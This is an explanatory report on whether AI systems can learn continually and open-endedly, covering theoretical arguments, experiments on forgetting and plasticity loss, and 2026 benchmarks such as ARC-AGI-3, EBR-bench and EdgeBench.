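Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argued in 2022 that no algorithm can find really new uses for objects as organisms do. Their argument is about affordances, the things that an object allows a particular creature to do. A screwdriver is made for driving screws, but a person can also open a paint tin with it, wedge a door or dig out a weed. The possible uses have no natural order, and knowing some of them isn't enough to deduce the rest. The three conclude that no algorithm can list the uses in advance, and that a program can't go beyond the possibilities its design allows for.

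People can't list all the uses of a screwdriver in advance either. They think of a new one when they have a stuck lid and a screwdriver within reach, and then they see whether it works. A machine that can try things and observe the results could learn in the same way. A program can list every use that can be described in English by printing all possible texts in order of length, but nearly all of them would be gibberish. The hard part is recognising the few that are useful.

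The best reply is that "useful" means useful to someone. An organism has to keep itself alive, which makes some things matter to it, while a machine gets its goals from a designer. This difference matters for open-ended learning because a learner without a fixed list of tasks needs some way of choosing what to learn next. But a designer can give a machine a very broad goal, such as seeking out situations it can't yet predict, without listing the discoveries it will lead to. Similarly, hunger and curiosity led people to recipes and theorems that evolution hadn't specified. Whether such a goal would keep a machine learning for decades is an empirical question.

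### What reasoning alone can settle

Some limits on machines can be proved without experiment. The clearest example, given in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), is that no machine, however intelligent, will compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. This can be proved because the ability and the kind of machine both have exact definitions, and those definitions conflict. A similar argument against general open-ended learning would have to show that such learning requires computing a function that people can compute but no Turing machine can. None of the arguments from complexity, Gödel's theorem or affordances shows this.

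Reasoning can also settle narrower questions. The right answer to some questions changes over time, such as "Who is the world chess champion?" A network with frozen weights responds to exactly the same input in the same way before and after the change, so it can't be reliably right both times. This claim about the method is sound for a network of any size, but it no longer applies once the network can read today's news, because the input is then different.

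The other premises in this debate are matters of degree, such as how fast the world changes, how much old knowledge still applies and how quickly a learner can adjust. Landgrebe and Smith, who harshly criticize existing benchmarks, predict for example that machines tested on constantly renewed material will fail on sequences absent from their training data. A network with frozen weights can handle some new material given as input, but only experiments can show whether a network can keep changing its weights for years without losing what it learned earlier.

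## Experiments on networks that must keep learning

A network whose weights keep changing may lose skills it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It may also slowly lose the ability to learn anything new, which they call loss of plasticity. Researchers have produced both failures in many experiments and have found remedies that partly work.

### How new training destroys old skills

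Forgetting happens because different skills share the same weights. Take a network with just two weights, which multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

Suppose the network has learned to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1), using the weights 1 and 1. It must now learn to answer 3 when the input is (1, 0). The second input is zero, so $w_2$ has no effect on this answer. Gradient descent therefore leaves $w_2$ unchanged and raises $w_1$ to 3. The network now gets the new question right, but its answer to the old one has gone from 2 to 4.

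With weights of 3 and −1, the network would have answered both questions correctly, so it had enough capacity for both. Training on the new question alone doesn't reach those weights, because the loss no longer depends on the old question. If the program alternates between the two questions, it does reach them. Researchers call this replay. But the network has to be retrained continually on an ever longer list of old material.

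In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the first well-known demonstration that a neural network can lose old knowledge when it learns something new. They taught a small network to add one to single digits and then to add two, and it quickly lost what it had learned about adding one. Modern language models have the same problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers who want to update a model have to retrain it on the old material as well as the new. The article contrasts these models with the human hippocampus, which stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little.

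### Updating large models without losing what they know

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) reduced the overlap in a language model with 1.3 billion weights. It replaced part of one layer with a pool of a million memory slots, of which each word uses only a few. When a new fact arrives, the program ranks the slots by how heavily the fact uses them compared with ordinary text, and changes only the top 500. After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts this way, one after another, its score on a separate set of general questions had fallen by 11%. The score fell by 89% when training could change every weight, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones.

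Varying the training examples also helps. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught twenty invented facts, one at a time, to a model with 4 billion weights. One fact was that a certain metal melts when it cools below −10 °C. When the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the final model correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen facts. With 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46% correctly.

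How well the model retained a fact depended on how the team taught the later facts. When the team taught the next ten facts with varied examples, the model still correctly answered 44% to 48% of questions about the original fact, however it had learned that fact. When the team used repeated statements instead, the model correctly answered only 8% or 9%.

Forgotten facts also left traces. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had once learned. Training had raised the log-probability the model gave to a sentence stating the fact, and in the median case 69% of that increase remained. So some of the apparent erasure may be a failure to use information still in the weights.

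For skills, one of the more successful methods makes a model its own teacher. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. Give the model a task together with an expert's answer to it. This copy is the teacher.
2. Give the same model the task without the expert's answer, and let it write its own. This copy is the student.
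3. Adjust the student's weights so that its probabilities for each next word move closer to the teacher's.
4. Repeat with other tasks.

The teacher's answers are fairly close to what the model would have written itself, so learning from them disturbs its other abilities less than copying an expert's text would. Trained this way, a model with 7 billion weights learned to use software tools, answer science questions and reason about medical cases, one skill after another, and kept the earlier skills. With ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on the experts' answers, each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began.

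Self-distillation also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model then answered 89% of questions about them correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. But Shenfeld and colleagues report that it still lost some of its earlier abilities. The method also depends on in-context learning, because the teacher has to make good use of the expert's answer. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights but beat it by seven points on one with 14 billion. O'Neill and colleagues had less success with a similar method, which preserved 27% to 31% of their earlier facts, compared with 46% for training directly on varied examples.

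Other researchers have looked for the weights in which forgetting occurs. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces much of it to words that never appear in the new data. Every training step pushes the probability of those words down slightly, and a standard training algorithm magnifies these pushes into full-sized changes. Changing one setting of that algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models with 160 million to 12 billion weights.

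*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) protects up to 99% of the directions in which each weight matrix can change, starting with those that matter most to its output. The paper reports that this "nearly eliminates forgetting" in large models. *CLaaS* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger language models forget more, but that evidence comes from models without this protection, so both findings could be right.

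A method that protects old knowledge can make it harder to correct. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, compared eight methods on one model with 8 billion weights. It measures forgetting with a standard quantity called backward transfer:

$$\text{backward transfer}=\frac{(e_1-s_1)+(e_2-s_2)+\dots+(e_{K-1}-s_{K-1})}{K-1}$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks, $s_1$ is the model's accuracy on the first task just after training on it, and $e_1$ is its accuracy on that task after training on all $K$ tasks. The sum omits the last task because no training follows it. If a model scores 80% on a task just after learning it and 30% at the end, that task enters the average as −50 points.

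When the model learned three unrelated tasks in turn, self-distillation was the only method that left it at or above its starting score on all three. But self-distillation did badly when the model had to keep up with monthly changes to Wikipedia. The model's score on facts that had *not* changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 (where 1 is perfect). Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did better at updating facts without damaging others. But its accuracy dropped when the model had to predict share prices from company filings, where the reward depends largely on luck. No method did well in every setting, so a single technique is unlikely to solve continual learning.

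### Losing the ability to learn

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on loss of plasticity, published in *Nature* as *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They turned the ImageNet photographs into a long series of small tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object make about half a million pairs. The network trained on 1,200 images for each pair, was tested on another 200 and then moved on to a new pair. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning.

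In the early tasks the networks got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. The team repeated the experiment 30 times and found the same decline with many designs and settings.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of image, then 10, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end it was 5% less accurate. Forgetting wasn't the cause, because the network kept training on the old kinds.

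In the most dramatic failure, a simulated ant-like robot was learning to walk with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It improved for about 3 million time steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every time, although its surroundings had not changed.

Many units in the failing networks had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. In many networks, a unit that outputs zero for every input can't recover through gradient descent, because a small change to its weights doesn't affect the loss. Other units had become near-copies of one another, so the networks had fewer distinct units for learning anything new. The weights had often grown large as well.

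Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the least useful units. For each hidden unit it keeps a running measure of usefulness, $u$, and updates it at every step:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's current output and the $w_k$ are the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit scores highly if it is often active and the next layer gives its output a lot of weight. The algorithm works as follows:

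1. Start with small random weights, and set every unit's age and usefulness to zero.
2. Train on the next example with ordinary gradient descent.
3. Add one to each unit's age and update its usefulness.
4. In each layer, multiply the number of units above a minimum age by a tiny replacement rate, and add the result to a running total.
5. When a layer's total passes 1, choose its least useful unit among those old enough. Give that unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights, age and usefulness to zero. Then subtract 1 from the total.
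6. Go back to step 2.

In the 100-image experiment, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was one in 100,000, so the algorithm replaced a unit there about once every 200 updates. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's output. The minimum age gives the unit time to become useful before the algorithm can replace it.

Continual backpropagation removed the loss of plasticity in both image experiments, and the simulated ant kept improving throughout its 50 million steps. Dohare and colleagues conclude that the problem is "not intrinsic to deep learning". They also say that sustained learning requires a random component such as these replacements, but their results only partly support this, because on the ImageNet pairs a penalty for large weights, with no added randomness, kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks.

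Language models lose plasticity as well. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, over and over. After each round they copied the model and measured how efficiently the copy learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. At first, learning the other languages helped the bigger models with Vietnamese. Eventually every model started to learn it less efficiently, although the effect was fairly small. The decline began after the first round in the smallest models, and after the seventh in one with 83 million weights.

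The team fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

$P$ is the number of weights, excluding the table that represents individual words, and $T$ is the number of training blocks, each of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. By this formula, the decline would start at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights. For 100 billion weights, it would start at about 81 trillion, roughly three times the 20 to 30 trillion tokens that LeCun cites for a large model's training. The larger estimate is a long extrapolation, because the formula was fitted to models at least 300 times smaller. But if it is even roughly right, a large model could learn for a long time before the decline began.

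Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that making networks larger will delay the loss but not prevent it. They call the loss a "fundamental and extremely general property" of training neural networks. That goes too far, because they tested only standard training methods. These included a standard form of weight decay, which also keeps weights small, but it didn't prevent the loss. *FIRE* (2026) reports more success with a method that partly resets a language model's weights before the model trains on new data. A model treated this way still performed well after a long period of earlier training that harmed an untreated model. Resetting all the weights did worse than leaving them alone, because it erased everything the model knew.

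### Models that learn from their own work

A system that learns while it works also has to decide which experiences to learn from. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with small models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Each model did 30 tasks a day for simulated users, mostly online shopping. Each night, a program trained a small set of added weights on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. The 127 runs each covered between two weeks and a year.

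Models that judged their own work improved for a while and then got worse. Kongsilp then had a separate model judge each attempt from the user's reaction. One version of this judge mistook polite thanks for success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. With a more careful version, four of five runs performed almost as well as runs with a judge that knew the true outcomes, but only for two weeks. By day 60 they had dropped to the level of the models that judged their own work. Their lessons were still mostly correct, but too few.

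In a customer-service test where users couldn't see whether the model had done its job, 80% of the lessons came from failures for which a user had thanked it. A human trainee who heard only polite thanks might also pick up bad habits, but would have other ways to check. These models were tiny by current standards, and a more capable model might evaluate its own work more accurately.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion weights edit them directly, without any training algorithm. The model had its marked answers to practice problems in mathematics and a way to test changes. It could, for example, find a direction in its internal activity that was associated with a failure and weaken the weights that produced that direction. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The edited model solved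 a problem on which the original had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space.

Three smaller models from the same family either made no edits or made edits that ruined their performance. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out that each session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another. The experiment shows that a model can improve its weights by reasoning about them, but not that it can learn continually.

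### Who says what can't be done

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) say that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once developers release them. In their view, engineers do the real work of learning when they choose the data, design the rewards and decide when to retrain. They propose a design with three parts. System A learns by observation, as an infant learns the sounds of its native language. System B learns by acting, as a toddler learns to walk. System M selects the kind of learning to use at any moment and the data to learn from.

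The parts are supposed to help each other. For example, System A could learn from video how objects usually move, which would leave System B with far fewer actions to try. Dupoux and colleagues suggest developing System M and the starting state of the other two through a process modelled on evolution. Their claim of "essentially nothing" is about the methods used in present systems, and it leaves out in-context learning. Their proposal assumes that another kind of machine could learn by itself, but it is a roadmap, without experimental results for the whole design.

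Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the *Nature* paper, also makes a method claim. In an October 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need updating. For example, a robot that can store a map of only one city would have to redraw the map whenever it moved to another, even if no city ever changed.

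Landgrebe and Smith start from a similar premise, that no model can fully capture reality, but conclude that general AI is impossible. Sutton and Javed's conclusion, that machines should never stop learning, seems the better inference, since people have general intelligence even though their models of the world are incomplete too.

Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The *Nature* experiments don't establish this, because they tested whether networks could still learn new things, and either never returned to old tasks or kept training the networks on them. The later work on sparse memory and self-distillation is better evidence that forgetting can be reduced, but neither method has eliminated it.

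Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, complains that a model has no good way to update its knowledge after it fails. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he left the company to work on this problem, so he too is presumably criticizing current methods rather than machine learning itself.

In an essay of June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and said he didn't expect a solution within the next few years, according to Transformer. Without continual learning, a model can't build up experience in a job as a human employee does. Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. All three think machines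 can learn continually, but they disagree about when. The experiments published by early December 2026 show clear progress, but none of them seems to be a satisfying solution.

Of these people, only Landgrebe and Smith claim that machine learning cannot achieve general open-ended learning even in principle, and none of the experiments supports that claim. Each experiment tests particular methods, and in several of them a modest change to the training removed much of the failure. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that nobody has yet shown a network learning new kinds of skill for years, and that Kongsilp's models deteriorated within months. But we would also expect this if the problem were solvable and researchers were still working on it.

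### Do the weights have to change?

Some researchers think that long contexts and good notes will make weight updates unnecessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects that simply scaling up existing systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it", so he rejects the method claim about frozen weights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that language models would transform society even if they never learned continually. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether they can learn continually.

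For facts, notes already work at least as well as weight updates. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test on natural disasters, a model with frozen weights answered 91% of the questions correctly when given the right article with each one, while the best weight update reached 89%. But in practice, a system has to find the right article itself.

Notes can also preserve lessons from experience. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with frozen weights that writes down short lessons after each task and looks them up when they seem relevant. When it was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of a system that could look up documents but didn't learn. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times as high, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the other system never solved. Another model could use the same notes,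 whereas changes to weights are harder to transfer.

But notes don't automatically prevent forgetting. In the Berkeley comparison, one method left the weights alone and kept rewriting the model's instructions. It gained almost 40 percentage points on questions about company finances, then lost nearly all of that gain once it began rewriting them for biology. Separate notes for each subject would avoid this, as long as the model could find the right ones. The Berkeley paper concludes that changing prompts isn't enough in most of its settings. But its main tests used a fairly small model with extended reasoning switched off. A stronger model might write much better notes, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC Prize's games.

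Some designs also combine the two approaches. Google's Titans has a large frozen model and a small memory network that changes its own weights whenever its input is surprising. If such a system kept acquiring skills for decades, it would count as a general open-ended learner by this report's definition, even though most of its weights never changed. To show that frozen weights rule out such learning, a critic needs to identify skills that can't be stored in notes, and these experiments provide no convincing examples.

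Developers also have practical reasons for keeping weights frozen. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, because its safety reviews and test results apply only to one exact set of weights. A model that learned from every conversation would also let malicious users teach it to behave badly. So frozen weights in released models are weak evidence that those models couldn't keep learning.

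## Tests of learning in unfamiliar tasks

Three tests introduced in 2026 measure how well AI systems learn during use. Each puts a model into an unfamiliar game or project and records its performance as it gains experience. The weights stay frozen, so any improvement comes from in-context learning rather than from the weight-updating methods that researchers are still trying to make reliable. If the method claim about frozen weights is right, this learning should be weak or soon stop.

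### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the third test in ARC Prize's series. In the first two, the test taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair illustrating a hidden rule, and had to apply the rule to a new grid. People found the first test easy, and two who tried its private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small video games.

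ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a game format in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, and no instructions explain what the keys do or how to win.

The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless, apart from basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green doesn't mean "go". To check that two games differed enough, they looked for a single program that could solve both. If it was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined, they considered the games too similar.

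The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI needed:

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the median number among people who completed the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human median scores 25% (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026), and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A cap keeps unusually fast solutions from scoring much more than 100%. Exploring uses actions but thinking doesn't, so the formula measures sample efficiency within the game.

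Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the score is

$$E=\frac{S_1+2S_2+3S_3+4S_4+5S_5}{15}$$

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two untrained people solved each one. A typical person might not finish them all. The baseline $h$ also leaves out anyone who gave up on a level.

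### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Scores that low mean the models learned almost nothing, not just that they were slow. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level, so completing a level earns at least 4% for that level. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, at the slowest speed allowed, would have scored about 0.3%.

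The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 failed at new games. In one game, Opus worked out by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined these facts into a way of copying the target picture. The models also confused new games with old ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, an arcade game with a ball and a paddle.

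These failures looked like good evidence that language models can only reuse patterns from their training, but later models soon did much better:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

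Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter post from July, extrapolated the trend on the chart and concluded that models would saturate the test by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra did so in September. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach exactly 100%. Its score on the standard setup is from ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

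The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the conversation gets long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* recounts a July dispute over this difference. OpenAI used its own setup because the standard one discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize defended using the same setup for every company's models. It now reports results from both setups.

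The adapted setup contains no hints about the games, so 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra and its memory features can do together. Across the reasoning levels ARC Prize allowed, Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapted setup and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one. Evidently Astra could work out the games but often lost information when it had to put everything it knew into notes. Such losses could matter more over months of work, when no context would be long enough to hold all the model's reasoning.

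In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating AI from humans, because an AI might solve a game but need far more exploration than a person.

This comparison counts only experience inside the game, not Astra's training or its thinking between moves. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. By Chollet's standard, which accounts for prior knowledge, it's less clear that Astra learns more efficiently than a person. But the human testers also had years of experience with objects and games.

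Researchers disagree about why the earlier models did poorly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes their failures to perception, not planning. ARC Prize had concluded that perception wasn't the limit, because a hand-built system of instructions and tools raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% without changing how it saw the grid. On another game, the model still scored 0% with the same system.

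Smaller systems have improved too. ARC Prize runs a contest for programs that work without an internet connection, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner for ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. Contestants build their programs for these particular games, so their results are weaker evidence of general learning than Astra's.

ARC Prize cautions that success at closed-ended games doesn't prove AGI, and this applies to Astra's results too. The games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the designers meant people to finish each game within about 20 minutes. Astra's results refute the claim that a model with frozen weights can't learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but they don't refute the claim that such a model would stop improving after a few weeks.

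### A board game played again and again

The research group Epoch AI tests whether models improve with practice. Its benchmark, EBR-bench, uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The player builds a deck of 24 cards and explores a wilderness. Damage removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so a careless player loses health, time and resources together. The benchmark covers the first five days, which contain 21 possible objectives and take an experienced person two to four hours.

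Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. Three leading models played up to 30 games in a row, took notes and were told that only the last fifth of their games would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below one expert's score of 20 objectives. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue a round and could play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue a round and lasted fewer than eight rounds, closer to the five rounds reached with random play.

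The models also tried few kinds of deck, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. Epoch AI then gave them a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, but this added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later, more detailed guide helped more.

Epoch AI warned at the time that another setup might get better results. Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that it hired, agreed. It praised the game as a test but found that EBR-bench "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the setup kept models from showing what they could do. One problem was compaction, in which a program condenses the model's context once it reaches a certain length. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction happened earlier, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The 13.3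 points equal nearly three objectives, so the headline result in July was partly due to the setup.

The models were also bad at taking notes. The auditors found that the models left contradictions uncorrected and recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of strategies. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined, reasonably, because keeping useful notes without being told how is part of learning on the job.

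In July and August, Epoch AI also recruited 15 people to play the game under conditions as close as possible to the models'. They could spend up to 60 paid hours on it, and two dropped out early. The players came from the test makers' personal and professional networks and had varying experience with the game, so they weren't a random sample of the public. The best human score so far is 21 out of 21.

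GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, the Epoch AI page of a researcher who works on the benchmark. The card lets a player avoid much of the planning that the game usually requires. Earlier models had used it without identifying how powerful it was, though the best of the recruited players had recognised this. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure broad skill, not whether a model could find one trick. But a test of open-ended learning should probably give some credit for discovering that one card can win the game. Epoch AI now reports that leading models play better than the median human on average, and occasionally as well as the best.

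A high score could simply mean that a model plays well from the start. Epoch AI therefore runs each model in two ways. In one, the model plays eight practice games followed by two that count. In the other, it plays only the two that count. The score is the better of the two counted games, and the learning score is the difference:

$$L=\text{best of two after practice}-\text{best of two without practice}$$

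Each side has two counted games, so a lucky game is about equally likely on either side. At the time of the audit, learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two to three.

Some models with frozen weights can now improve through practice and notes, but it is less clear how long they can keep improving. A person can need dozens of games to master Earthborne Rangers, but Epoch AI stopped running 18-game series because the extra practice had little effect. It made that decision in September, however, before it reported the gain by Opus 5.5.

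### A day's work on one project

In July, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published *EdgeBench* (2026), a test with 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours for each. An AI agent works for at least 12 hours and can test its work along the way. It can also submit the work to a separate program, which checks it against hidden criteria and returns feedback. The Remote Labor Index scores only finished projects, but EdgeBench records how the score changes over the whole run. The researchers collected about 38,000 hours of agents' work.

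One agent had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 raised its best score by a tenth of a point or more. The feedback showed that its worst errors were in the speed and separation of the two black holes. The agent concentrated on those and raised that part of the score from 64 to 89 in about an hour. Its overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

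Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far closely follows a curve called a log-sigmoid:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S(t)$ is the score after $t$ hours. $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time taken to get halfway there, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the score rises around that point. Suppose the ceiling is 60, the halfway time is 2 hours and $\beta$ is 1. The score is then 30 after 2 hours, 45 after 6 and 54 after 18, so the second tripling of the time adds less than the first.

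The researchers derive the curve from a simple picture of progress. Let $x$ be the fraction of the attainable score that the agent already has. Then

$$\frac{dx}{d\log t}=\beta\,x(1-x)$$

The equation has a factor $x$ because the parts of a task that the agent has solved help with the rest, and a factor $1-x$ because fewer parts remain as it solves more. The logarithm comes from assuming that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed. Solving the equation gives the log-sigmoid.

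The curve explains 99.8% of the variation in the averages, but this is limited evidence for it, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the plateaus and jumps in each one. Several other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39. The forecasts are better evidence, because curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted scores up to the twelfth hour with a typical error of less than one point.

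ByteDance's researchers also report that learning speed doubles about every three months. They chose 18 tasks on which models had similar first scores, averaging about 7 out of 100, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. That gain grew roughly eightfold in 221 days, from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of the newer models' submissions were also improvements.

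Similar first scores reduce the influence of prior knowledge but can't remove it, because a newer model may understand the subject better and so make better use of the same feedback. The trend also can't continue for long on these tasks, because no model can gain more than about 93 points.

### Learning, repeated tries and unfinished work

A best-so-far score can rise without any learning. Someone who throws a die six times and keeps the best result averages about 5.6, compared with 3.5 for one throw. An agent that submits 224 answers likewise has many chances to get a high score by luck.

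*EdgeBench* tested whether repeated tries alone could explain the improvement, using Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. The model scored 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts that each started from nothing. Repeated tries therefore don't explain all the improvement, at least for this model. The comparison doesn't measure how much the model learned within each two-hour attempt, since the restarts include that learning too.

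But the continuous run kept its unfinished program as well as its experience, so some of its 6.9-point advantage may come from having that program to build on. Similarly, a student who revises one essay all day may improve it every hour and still start her next essay no better than she started this one. A stricter test would delete the program and let the agent keep only its notes.

EBR-bench is closer to that stricter test because each game starts afresh, and the model can bring only notes and summaries from earlier games. Epoch AI was therefore measuring whether the model became a better player, while *EdgeBench* measured whether a piece of work improved. This difference largely explains why their results seemed to conflict in July, when both had tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

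Feedback probably mattered too. *EdgeBench* agents could run tests and often received detailed criticism of their submissions, while the models playing Earthborne Rangers had to discover which objectives counted. Many *EdgeBench* tasks also involve familiar work, such as programming. The disagreement has mostly disappeared because Epoch AI has also found learning in newer models.

*EdgeBench* cautions that the fitted ceiling, $S_{\max}$, describes the period measured and isn't necessarily an absolute limit. Even a perfect open-ended learner's curve would level off on these tasks, because every task has a maximum score. After mastering one task, such a learner would move on to others. A ceiling well below the maximum does suggest that the model tested would gain little from more time, but newer models got further. After 12 hours, GPT-5.4 had reached 39.3 and GPT-5.5 48.4.

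Researchers looking for open-endedness would have to give one agent a long series of different tasks and let it keep what it learned. If each new kind of task took less time than the last, and this continued for months, the agent would be accumulating skill. *EdgeBench* doesn't test this because its agents don't carry experience from one task to another.

### Right most of the time

An AI system can learn a skill and still use it unreliably. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of the 18 models they tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. These five averaged 86% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and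 colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure only a model's best performance, so they don't show how badly it can do.

Small error rates compound over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with errors falling at random, completes 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time but 255 steps only about 8% of the time.

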